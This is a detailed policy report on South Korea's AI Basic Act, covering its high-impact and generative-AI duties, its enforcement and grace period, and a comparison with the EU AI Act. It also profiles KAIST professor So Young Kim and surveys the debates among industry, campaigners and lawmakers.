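# So Young Kim and the debate over South Korea's AI Basic Act

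## What the AI Basic Act requires and how it differs from the EU AI Act

So Young Kim is a professor of science and technology policy at KAIST, a South Korean research university, where she works on research funding and the governance of emerging technology. Since January 2026, South Korea's debate over AI regulation has centered on the AI Basic Act. Readers need to know the Act's terms to understand the positions people take on it.

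The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. It promotes the AI industry and regulates some uses of AI, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers both parts. Older laws on privacy, copyright and telecommunications still apply.

### How the law came about

A comprehensive AI bill first reached the National Assembly in 2021, but it had still not passed when the general election of April 2024 put its survival in doubt. Members of the new Assembly then proposed their own bills, which a subcommittee merged into one text in November 2024. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of merged bills at 19, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts it at 20. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science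 and ICT' Clause Processed*, MSIT added one of the Act's tougher provisions, Article 40, which gives it the power to investigate businesses, only at the subcommittee's meeting of 21 November.

The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024. *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the vote, divides the law into three parts: national institutions for AI policy, support for industry, and a "trust foundation" for high-impact and generative AI. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

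Much of the detail is in an enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in what the Act leaves open. MSIT took comments on a draft from 12 November to 22 December 2025, and the President signed the final version, Decree No. 36053, the day before it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). Commentary from 2025 therefore describes either the Act alone or a draft of the decree.

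By then the Assembly had already amended the Act. It passed Law No. 21311 at the end of December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the original Act applied. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a staggered start in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Changes that needed no further regulation, such as a reorganised presidential committee on AI strategy, applied from 22 January, and the remainder followed on 21 July. Most of that remainder is industrial and social policy:

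- Public bodies must give AI products priority when they buy goods and services.
- The state may pay part or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them.
- Ministries can direct a government-backed venture fund towards AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission.

The government approved a revised decree to match the amendment on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The amendment also gave "AI-vulnerable groups" a stronger position in impact assessments. In the draft decree of May 2026, that term covered disabled people, older people, job-seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region.

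### When a system counts as high-impact

The Act's heaviest duties attach to high-impact AI, and the definition has two halves. The system must have the potential to affect human life, physical safety or basic rights significantly, and someone must be using it in one of the areas that Article 2 lists. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives ten:

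- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- the operation of transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
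- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by decree, but the government has added none so far. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* interprets this as deliberate reluctance to widen oversight.

Article 33 requires an AI business operator to make the first decision on whether an AI system is high-impact, before offering the product or service. MSIT's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, divide this review into two steps that match the two halves of the definition, as Andrew Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The operator first checks whether the use falls in a listed area and, if it does, whether the system could do significant harm there. The criteria for the second step differ by sector. For medical devices, the answer depends on the device's class under the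 Digital Medical Products Act. For decisions about individuals, the operator considers whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights and whether the person could recover from the harm.

Human review matters a great deal in this second step. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, meets the first step because hiring is a listed area. The guidelines generally treat it as outside the category if a recruiter with real authority studies each application and makes the decision, but it probably falls inside if the recruiter merely signs off on the ranking. This factor comes from the guidelines, not Article 2. It explains why Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* could describe high-impact AI as "fully automated systems", which is narrower than the statutory definition. It also helps to explain the government's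 position at the launch that no service then on the Korean market qualified, though level 4 self-driving cars (able to drive without a human within set conditions) might later.

An operator unsure whether its system is high-impact can send the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) a description of its service and ask for confirmation. This step is optional. Under the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a business that already considers its system high-impact can carry out the duties without asking. MSIT's answer is administrative guidance, and a court could reach a different conclusion.

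### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 requires five things of the operator, and leaves room for the national committee to add more:

- a plan for managing risk
- a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the outline of its training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- a plan for protecting users
- human management and supervision of the system
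- documents that prove the operator has done all this

Article 27 of the decree requires the operator to post the main points of the first three plans at its premises or on its website, along with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. The operator may leave out trade secrets. It must keep the supporting records for five years.

These five duties concern process, and none sets a level of accuracy that a system has to reach. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also finds no clear rule on fairness or bias in the Act. The duty to carry out impact assessments is weaker still, since Article 35 only requires operators to "make efforts" to assess a high-impact system's effect on basic rights before they offer it. Operators have an incentive to do so because public bodies must give preference to products whose makers have done the assessment.

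The Article 34 duties apply to both kinds of AI business operator, those that develop and provide AI and those that offer products or services using a developer's AI. The guidelines divide the work according to what each operator controls. For example, the developer tests the model and builds in a way to stop it, while the business that deploys it watches for failures in use and handles complaints.

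The decree also treats the second business as having taken the risk, explanation and user-protection measures if the developer has already taken them and the business has not made a major change to the system's function. Eichen doubts that this is a complete exemption, and expects the business to adapt the developer's measures to its own setting. The business must still handle supervision and record-keeping itself. A business that makes a major change, such as building a general-purpose model into a hiring system, legally becomes a developer and takes on a developer's duties.

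The Act also defines a "user" as someone who receives an AI product or service, and it gives users no duties. An "affected person" is someone whose life, safety or basic rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service, whether or not they use it. An employer that merely buys a hiring tool therefore appears to be a user, while an applicant the tool ranks is an affected person. Article 3 entitles affected persons to a meaningful explanation of an AI system's result, within technical and reasonable limits. But this entitlement is one of the Act's basic principles, and the provisions on investigations and fines do not mention it.

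### Generative AI and very large models

Generative AI produces text, sound, images or video by imitating the data fed into it. Article 31 requires the operator to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI and to label what the system produces. The advance notice is also required for high-impact AI. These duties apply to the business that deals with the user. Bizhankook reports that they apply to OpenAI, Google and Naver, the largest Korean internet company, when these companies offer their own models directly to the public. They do not apply to a person who makes a video with one of the companies' tools and posts it.

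How visible a label must be depends on the content. For ordinary output, a machine-readable mark such as a watermark or metadata is enough if the user also sees one plain notice. A chatbot can show the notice in its interface, but a file that the user can download or share needs its own label. Deepfakes, meaning sounds, images and videos that people could mistake for reality, always need a label that a person can perceive, and under MSIT's guidelines an AI-generated video must show a logo from beginning to end. Artistic works may carry the label in a form that does not spoil them. No notice or label is needed where the use of AI is already obvious, or where a business uses the system only for internal work.

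Article 32 covers the largest models, and the decree sets three conditions that a system must meet together. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists them as training that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the use of cutting-edge technology, and a likelihood of widespread and significant effects on basic rights. The decree counts the total amount of computation, but several commentaries, including Eichen's, mistakenly express the threshold in operations "per second", which is a measure of a computer's speed.

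The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. Under the guidelines, developers update their record of risks every quarter, and a group independent of the development and sales teams assesses those risks. Developers report serious incidents to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of them and give a first account of their response within seven days. The category can overlap with high-impact AI, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, so a very large model used in a hospital could fall under both sets of rules.

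The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but exempts systems used only for national defence or security. A foreign operator without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $662 million, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*), revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of more than one million Korean users a day. A smaller company must also appoint one if MSIT fines it for ignoring an order.

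### Investigations and fines

MSIT may open an investigation when it learns of a possible breach or receives a complaint. Its officials can then inspect premises, examine business records and demand data. If they find a breach, the minister can order the operator to stop or correct it. This power covers only some of the duties, and fines apply to a separate list, so the consequence of a breach depends on which article the operator violated.

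| Duty | Who owes it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of high-impact or generative AI (Article 31(1)) | The business that offers the service | Fine |
| Labels on generated content and deepfakes (Article 31(2) and (3)) | The business that offers the service | Order to correct; fine for ignoring the order |
| Safety measures for very large models (Article 32) | The developer | Order to correct; fine for ignoring the order |
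| Review of whether a system is high-impact (Article 33) | Every AI business operator | None listed |
| Measures for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Developers and businesses that use their AI | Order to correct; fine for ignoring the order |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Operators of high-impact AI | None listed |
| Domestic representative (Article 36) | Large foreign operators | Fine |

The maximum fine is 30 million won in every case, or about $20,700 at the rate the Future of Privacy Forum used. A company that neglects risk management for a high-impact system can avoid a fine by complying once MSIT orders it to, but a company that fails to give the advance notice cannot avoid one this way. The difference has little practical effect for now because MSIT is withholding fines for at least a year from January 2026, with narrow exceptions.

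The gap in Article 33 may matter more, because the operator decides for itself whether its system is high-impact and the Act sets no penalty for a careless review. To act against an operator that wrongly cleared its system, MSIT would have to show that the system was high-impact all along and then proceed under Article 34.

### The EU AI Act compared

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, the only comprehensive AI law older than Korea's. MSIT's guideline on operators' duties cites the EU Act as a main reference and matches each Korean duty to its articles. Both laws require risk management, documentation and human oversight in sensitive uses, but they are less alike outside these core requirements.

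The EU Act bans some AI practices outright, while the Korean Act bans none. *Implications of the EU AI Act for South Korea's Social Security System* (Ki-tae Kim and Young-Kyu Shin, 2025) describes the EU Act's four levels of risk and places social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, in the highest, "unacceptable". Article 5 bans social scoring and other practices, such as indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. A Korean agency that scored citizens would be making decisions in an area the Korean Act lists, so it would probably need a risk plan and a supervisor. Only another law, such as the one on personal data, could stop the scoring.

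Below its bans, the EU Act has three levels: high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a large remainder that it barely regulates. Under the Korean law, one system can belong to several groups, so the groups are not levels like the EU's. Both laws use applications and computing power as criteria, although Asia News Network associates the first with the European law and the second with the Korean one. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, and it does not require Korea's two further conditions.

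The two laws' lists of sensitive uses overlap heavily, and both include hiring, credit, education and medical devices, but the laws exempt listed systems on different grounds. Under Article 6 of the EU Act, a provider can argue that a listed system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Software that ranks job applicants profiles them, so it is high-risk in the EU even if a recruiter reads the files carefully, while in Korea that human review may exempt it. This is probably the largest practical difference between the two laws for this kind of software.

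European law also requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, to complete a conformity assessment before sale, though for many systems it may do this itself. Korea requires operators only to review for themselves whether a system is high-impact, and supports voluntary certification. The EU places most of the obligations on the provider, while Korea divides them between the developer and the business that builds a service on the developer's work. But the EU also regulates "deployers", a category that covers anyone who uses an AI system professionally, including an employer that buys a hiring tool. If the tool is high-risk, the employer must assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. The Korean Act has no equivalent duty for an employer that counts as a user.

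The EU Act's maximum fines are much larger than Korea's. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the high-risk duties. The Korean maximum is less than a thousandth of €35 million and does not vary with a company's size.

The Korean Act gives more attention to supporting industry than the EU Act does. The EU Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, and for some help to small firms, but it is mainly a law about product safety and rights. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) list of articles, the amended Korean Act has a chapter of 17 articles on developing technology and industry, covering subjects from training data and data centres to start-ups and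 expansion abroad. Only six articles, 31 to 36, place duties on AI businesses.

The two laws' timetables have also moved further apart. The EU amended its Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, as White & Case note. Under the new dates, given in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Korea passed its law second, but its duties for sensitive uses of AI have applied since January 2026, almost two years before the earlier EU date.

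## So Young Kim's work and her public statements on AI regulation

A limited search, mostly in Korean, found no public statement by So Young Kim on the AI Basic Act or on AI regulation in general. She has a documented career in science policy and took part in one summit on AI governance, but neither shows what she thinks of the Act.

### Research and posts

Kim studied at Seoul National University and then Northwestern University in the United States, where she completed her doctorate in 2004. She specialised there in international political economy and mathematical methods in the social sciences, according to *So Young Kim*, a biography from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science. She taught political science at Florida Atlantic University before joining KAIST in February 2007, according to *So Young KIM*, her entry at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology (KAST).

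Most of her work concerns how governments fund science and evaluate the results. The projects GESDA lists include choosing strategic areas of basic research, measuring the social impact of public R&D programmes, and studying whether Kenya could build a university on KAIST's model. This expertise is relevant to the part of the Act that promotes AI research and industry. Despite her interest in emerging technology, none of the publications or projects GESDA names is specifically about AI.

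Her closest institutional link to AI policy is probably the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a KAIST centre that she used to direct. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a common label for new technologies including AI, robotics and biotechnology. GESDA's undated biography still lists her as the centre's director, but KAIST's *So Young Kim*, which mentions a 2024 award, lists that job among her past positions and gives her title as Vice President of the International Office. The most recent dated source, 박 (2026), in *[인사] KAIST*, is a list of university appointments published on 27 July 2026. It lists 김소영 (Kim So-young) as head of international cooperation, which appears to be the post in KAIST's profile.

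Kim has also sat on several government committees, some of them for MSIT. The committees dealt with the long-term direction of science, R&D evaluation and the supply of scientists and engineers. MSIT gave her a minister's award for "National Strategic Technology" in 2024.

Her most prominent work on a contested technology was for a different ministry, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, which had set up a committee to review how Korea manages spent nuclear fuel. Kim became the committee's chair in July 2020. Moon reported in *New Chairperson of the Spent Nuclear Fuel Review Committee Appointed* that she would be responsible for the public discussion of a temporary storage facility at the Wolseong nuclear plant. KAST lists her as chair from May 2019 to April 2021, perhaps counting an earlier period as an ordinary member. The job gave her experience of public consultation about a technological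 risk, though it involved a single industry and a known hazard, while the AI Basic Act covers many industries and uses.

From 2016 to 2018, she was a member of a World Economic Forum Global Future Council, one of the forum's expert advisory groups. According to her KAIST profile, she has also advised the World Bank, the World Health Organization, several United Nations agencies and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, among others, on the use of science in development aid and the governance of emerging technology. The profile does not list which organisations she advised on each subject, so it is unclear which of them, if any, she advised on AI.

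### The KAIST-NYU summit of February 2026

On 6 and 7 February 2026, about two weeks after the Act took effect, New York University's Center for Bioethics and a KAIST research centre directed by Kyung Ryul Park held the AI and Digital Governance Summit in New York. KAIST lists Kim among its centre's people. KAIST (2026) reported that 60 specialists from universities, industry and civil society took part, including staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and that about 450 people attended the public discussion on the second day.

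The organisers wanted the summit to produce recommendations that governments and companies could use. They set up three working groups in December 2025 to prepare, and participants in New York decided on the recommendations through discussion and voting.

- **Governance Requirements** discussed the need for closer oversight and monitoring of high-risk AI systems.
- **Institutional Architecture** considered how to design bodies that oversee AI. It looked at three existing models from other fields: the US Food and Drug Administration, the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects.
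- **Implementation Pathways** dealt with short-term governance tools and standards of corporate responsibility that could apply while international rules are still missing.

The second group's subject is especially relevant to Korea because the Korean Act lets a business decide for itself whether its AI system is high-impact, whereas new drugs, new aircraft designs and many studies on human subjects need approval before they can go ahead. A participant who wanted an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would probably find the Korean law too weak. But KAIST's report does not include the text of the recommendations or the vote results, so it is unclear whether the participants favoured any of the three models.

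Kim's recorded part in the summit is small. KAIST's report names her, Park and Hyungjun Kim among the researchers who presented Korea's research on AI governance, but it does not describe what she presented, place her in a working group or quote her. It quotes Park, who called the summit an attempt to take AI governance "beyond technical regulation" into international cooperation and the design of institutions. Kim may or may not share this view.

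### Her statements on other subjects

The search found one dated statement by Kim on science policy, made nine months before the Assembly passed the Act. On 21 March 2024, a presidential commission launched a 14-member committee on science and technology in Seoul, chaired by Kim. Korea was short of scientists, and the committee's task was to propose better conditions for young researchers, laboratories and talent from abroad. Asia Economy's *National Integration Committee Launches Special Task Force for Science and Technology Collaboration* quotes her, in English translation, as saying that the committee would help researchers "immerse themselves in creative and challenging research". In her view, material support and economic incentives alone would not be enough. Her reported remarks concern working conditions in science and do not mention AI or its regulation.

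RnDcircle, an online directory of Korean laboratories, also lists Kim as a regular columnist for the newspapers Asia Economy, from August 2013 to March 2016, and Kyunghyang Shinmun, a daily, from April to December 2016. The directory is not very reliable, since her entry includes degrees that clearly belong to other people. If its dates are right, both columns ended about eight years before the Act passed, so they could contain her earlier opinions on technology policy but not her opinion of the Act.

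## The disputes over scope, industry promotion and enforcement

Businesses, campaigners, lawyers and politicians in Korea disagree about the AI Basic Act, mainly over who should have duties under it, whether one law should both promote and regulate AI, and how soon the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) should punish breaches.

### Who should carry the duties

Industry's main complaint is that companies often cannot tell whether the Act applies to them. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), a lobby group for big business, sent MSIT 19 requests for changes, as 박 reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). The first concerns AI that a company builds for its own staff. It is unclear under the Act whether this makes the company an AI business operator, and even less clear when a holding company shares a system with its subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. The FKI wants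 MSIT to treat such systems differently from commercial services, unless they are high-impact. Drug companies have a similar problem, because the guidelines exempt AI used as a research tool but do not make clear whether this covers software used to find new drugs or predict whether they are toxic.

According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked at a seminar on 16 November whether the Act's item on hiring and loan screening also covers insurance premiums, automated investment and decisions about staff after they are hired. Kang did not want all of these classed as high-impact, but wanted companies to be able to predict which would be. Human review complicates the question, because if a bank employee looks at an AI score before refusing a loan, someone has to work out how much the score affected the decision.

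Companies do seem to need help. MSIT's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). But 212 of them were about transparency, such as how to label AI output, so the figures are only weak evidence that companies struggle most with the high-impact category.

The FKI also wants the law to separate the duties of developers from those of businesses that build services on their AI. If a company turns ordinary office software into a high-impact service, the FKI says, that company should manage the risk. The FKI would also replace the public summary of an operator's safety measures with a duty on developers to give the information to the businesses that use their AI. At present developers only have to "make efforts" to share it. The change would help those businesses, but the public would lose the summary.

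### The hospital example

Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean campaign group, thinks the Act covers too few organisations. In *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026), an interview with the health researcher Seong-Yi Kim, Chang calls the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI the Act's biggest problem. In Chang's hypothetical example, a global company develops a general-purpose model, the Korean telecoms company KT adapts it for the local market, a hospital buys the result, and its decisions affect the hospital's patients.

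If the product is a tool for diagnosing cancer, and it counts as high-impact, the duties fall as follows:

| Party | Position under MSIT's guidelines | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Global company | Developer | Safety measures if the model is large enough; unclear whether the high-impact duties apply to a general-purpose model |
| KT | Developer that also offers the product | Review of whether the tool is high-impact, notice to the hospital, and the Article 34 measures |
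| Hospital | User | None |
| Patient | Affected person | None |

If the tool misses a tumour, the Act does not require the hospital to tell the patient why. Article 3 provides for an explanation, but the Act sets no procedure or penalty to enforce this. KT must have plans for explaining results and protecting users, but the "user" here is the hospital. The patient can read the summary that KT has to publish, contact the person named as the tool's supervisor, and complain to MSIT, which could then investigate KT. To bring a claim against the hospital, the patient would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical negligence.

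Chang cites a real hiring case in which someone asked a public body why its AI software had rejected an applicant. The body replied only that it had bought the software from another company, which had given the applicant a B. Chang says the EU's law requires organisations that use such systems to explain and document their use.

Chang spoke on 5 January 2026, before MSIT published its final guidelines. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), by Sangchul Park, shows that those guidelines may leave KT with fewer duties than Chang assumed. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and sits on a division of the presidential AI committee. He writes that a health-care service is high-impact only if medical professionals cannot actively intervene, and a medical device only if it is in the highest risk class. A tool whose results a doctor checks would therefore probably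 not be high-impact unless it was in that class. Even if it were high-impact, the decree exempts digital medical products from some or all of the Article 34 duties when the company complies with the law on those products.

A serious argument for this arrangement is that medical regulators know more about diagnostic tools than MSIT does, and a second set of rules could add cost without making the tools safer. MSIT also worried that treating every organisation that uses AI as an operator would burden the whole economy. But the argument is stronger on safety than on explanation, because a patient cannot learn from a regulator's approval why a tool gave a particular result.

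Courts may not accept MSIT's reading of the Act either. The Act defines one kind of operator as a business that provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI. Park thinks this describes a hospital or employer better than a company that resells software, and the guidelines do not bind judges. Kang points to a related gap, in which a lender that builds its own screening system could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Lee Gwang-uk, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, argues more narrowly in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that internal use, such as summarising documents, does not by itself make a company an operator. The FKI could accept a rule that closed the gap for lenders, since its request about internal systems leaves out high-impact AI.

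Chang wants people affected by AI to have rights of their own. Organisations would have to tell people when AI is being applied to them, and people could ask for an explanation, object to the result, take part in impact assessments, or refuse to have AI applied to them. Chang admits that an individual right of refusal is hard to design for systems whose effects are collective. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, adds that the Act says too little about compensation. Jeong is partly concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many quick steps, making it hard to find out afterwards which step went wrong and which company was responsible. Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wants the government to assess the social and economic costs of new rules before it passes them.

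Another objection is that judging AI systems one by one misses the harm they do together. KAIST's report on the KAIST-NYU summit includes this concern without naming who raised it. Such harm could occur even if each organisation does its job well. For example, fifty employers might rank applicants with the same software, while a recruiter at each one carefully reads the files. Under MSIT's guidelines, each use would probably fall outside the high-impact category. Yet an applicant whom the software underrates could be disadvantaged at all fifty. No single employer would see the pattern, so a public body would probably have to look for it.

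Better evidence could resolve much of this. MSIT could publish its answers to companies that asked whether their systems were high-impact, so outsiders could check whether similar systems got similar answers. To test Chang's complaint, researchers would need to know how many hospitals and employers use AI in the listed areas without owing any duties, and what happens when patients and applicants ask them for explanations. A court ruling on the definition of an operator would settle the legal question. To measure cumulative harm, researchers would have to follow the same people's applications across many employers or lenders.

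### Whether one law should promote and regulate AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a detailed critique of the Act in 2025, titled *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*. ITIF does not object to combining national strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one law. It sees an advantage in a single vision backed by public money, but warns that a mistake in one part will weaken the others. It approves of the national strategy and most of the support for industry, but dislikes the priority given to small firms.

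ITIF's criticism is mainly about regulation. It argues that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover statistical models in spreadsheets, that labels are easy to defeat, and that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk. It also thinks the high-impact duties will produce paperwork. It wants each ministry to set measurable targets for AI in its field, with a national standards institute designing the tests. This could be stricter than the present law in one respect, because a diagnostic tool might have to reach a set level of accuracy, which Article 34 does not require. But patients would not get the explanation that Chang wants just because a tool passed its test.

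Some politicians would go further in industry's favour. Ahn Cheol-soo, a former technology entrepreneur in the conservative People Power Party, told The Asia Business Daily (2026) that Korea should not seek a "mechanical balance" between promotion and regulation. He accepts rules for fundamental risks, but argues that Korea should not regulate as strictly as the leaders, the United States and China, because it has less talent and capital. He also wants the Assembly to revise the Act at least once a year.

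Park's account suggests that the main harm has been weaker protection of the public, caused by the wish to spare industry. Park argues that MSIT put promotion and regulation into one bill so that each side would get something. Officials informally suggested that their main aim was a legal basis for promotion, and that they included regulation to win support from civil-society groups and progressive lawmakers. MSIT had originally wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later". The National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting this principle in 2023, and the Assembly eventually did so.

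MSIT then used the decree and guidelines to reduce the burden on business. It classed hospitals and employers as users, so the law protects them instead of giving them duties. In Park's example, the companies that develop and resell hiring software owe their duties to the employer, not the applicant. Park believes this approach comes partly from MSIT's history as a telecoms regulator. Telecoms law protects customers from powerful network operators, but an AI start-up has no such power over a large hospital that buys its software.

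Rulemaking is only part of the cause, because the Act itself requires notice to "users" and plans to protect "users". MSIT's interpretation worsened a problem that the Assembly had created. Park is also a participant in the dispute, having chaired the group whose draft became the model for the presidential committee's plan to amend the Act, and readers cannot check the officials' informal remarks. Park does not want heavier regulation overall and would remove many duties that apply while a system is in use, limit compulsory impact assessments to public bodies at first, and leave more to sector-specific laws.

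Campaigners draw a different conclusion from MSIT's double role. Chang argues that a ministry whose main job is to promote technology will favour promotion, and wants the Human Rights Commission to take part in impact assessments. Chang says MSIT's draft rules covered rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination but left out labour rights and the right to health. Jeon Chang-bae, chair of the International Association for AI Ethics, wants a national ethics committee under the prime minister's office, according to *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해* (박, 2026).

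MSIT's budget supports their description of its priorities. In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026), 박 reported from figures obtained by the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee that the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because data centres cost far more than inspectors or safety research. The number of staff who enforce the Act would be a better measure of how seriously MSIT takes regulation.

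ITIF, Park and Chang all want more sector-specific rules. ITIF and Park want to avoid badly fitting or duplicate rules, while Chang thinks health and labour need stronger laws of their own. On 6 November 2026 the presidential committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before creating new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said ministries would follow a common direction centred on the Act so that companies could plan and the public could feel safe, as 조 reported in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026).

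The planned amendment will help test the claim that a ministry for industry cannot protect the public. The presidential committee has told MSIT to replace "user" with "affected person" as the term for those the Act protects, and to divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and organisations that use AI. If MSIT proposes these changes and the Assembly passes them, the claim will look weaker. If MSIT drops them to spare business, Park's account will look stronger. To judge ITIF's claim that regulation holds back the rest of the law, researchers would need to compare South Korea's compliance costs and number of delayed or abandoned products with those of countries that regulate AI through separate laws.

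### Delay, the grace period and enforcement

Lawmakers knew the Act was unfinished when they passed it. On 17 December 2024 the chair of the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee said the bill should go forward "with the passenger doors open", and that amendments could fix it later. In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jung-a and 13 colleagues proposed delaying enforcement for three years.

The case for delay was that companies could not prepare for rules they had not seen. The presidential committee likewise argued in its action plan that developers should have had time to invest in safety after the detailed rules were final. The President signed the decree only a day before the Act applied. In September 2025, the Human Rights Commission objected to postponement. A delay would have suspended the duties as well as the fines, leaving people without even the limited protection the Act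 offers.

Hwang's bill failed to win enough support in committee. MSIT instead adopted a grace period of at least one year, close to what ITIF had recommended. The grace period covers both fines and investigations, although MSIT will still investigate serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. It might therefore investigate a fatal misdiagnosis, but probably not a complaint about a missing AI notice. Lee Geun-woo, another lawyer at Hwawoo, stresses in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the government has suspended only the penalties, so companies must still comply. Lee advises companies to record their reasons even when they decide that a system is not high-impact.

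A limited search found no report of a fine or formal investigation under the Act by early December 2026, though this does not show that there were none. Revision of the rules is easier to trace:

- **Notices.** MSIT published draft notices on the duties of high-impact operators in March and on the safety of very large models in July. It had finalised neither by late October, according to the FKI, which wants them soon so that companies know what to prepare.
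- **Guidelines.** The government began revising the high-impact guidelines in September. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).
- **Bills.** Lawmakers proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August, as 안 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category.

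The bills do not divide neatly by party. A member of the governing Democratic Party proposed the lighter labelling rule, while a People Power Party member wants the state to designate and control models that threaten national security. Ahn's bill would require developers to embed machine-readable labels and service providers to add visible ones.

The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. If MSIT ended it then but published the new guidelines in June, companies would face fines under criteria that were about to change. MSIT can avoid this by extending the grace period, which it promised would last at least one year. But an extension would delay any evidence about whether enforcement works.

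Jeon thinks that even full enforcement would achieve little, and describes the penalties as a slap on the wrist compared with those in the EU. He was speaking after a scandal over students who used AI to cheat in exams. The scandal has little bearing on the size of the fines, because the Act places no duties on people who use AI. Jeon's criticism is more relevant to large companies, for which 30 million won is trivial. Still, an order to correct or stop a service could cost them much more than the fine.

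Notices and labels are visible to outsiders, so researchers could check a sample of Korean AI services now and repeat the check after the grace period ends. The threat of fines may matter less than Jeon believes if most companies already comply, but if compliance improves only once fines begin, the grace period will have delayed it. Compliance with the high-impact duties is harder to observe, so MSIT would have to publish how many complaints it received, how many it investigated, and what it ordered companies to change.
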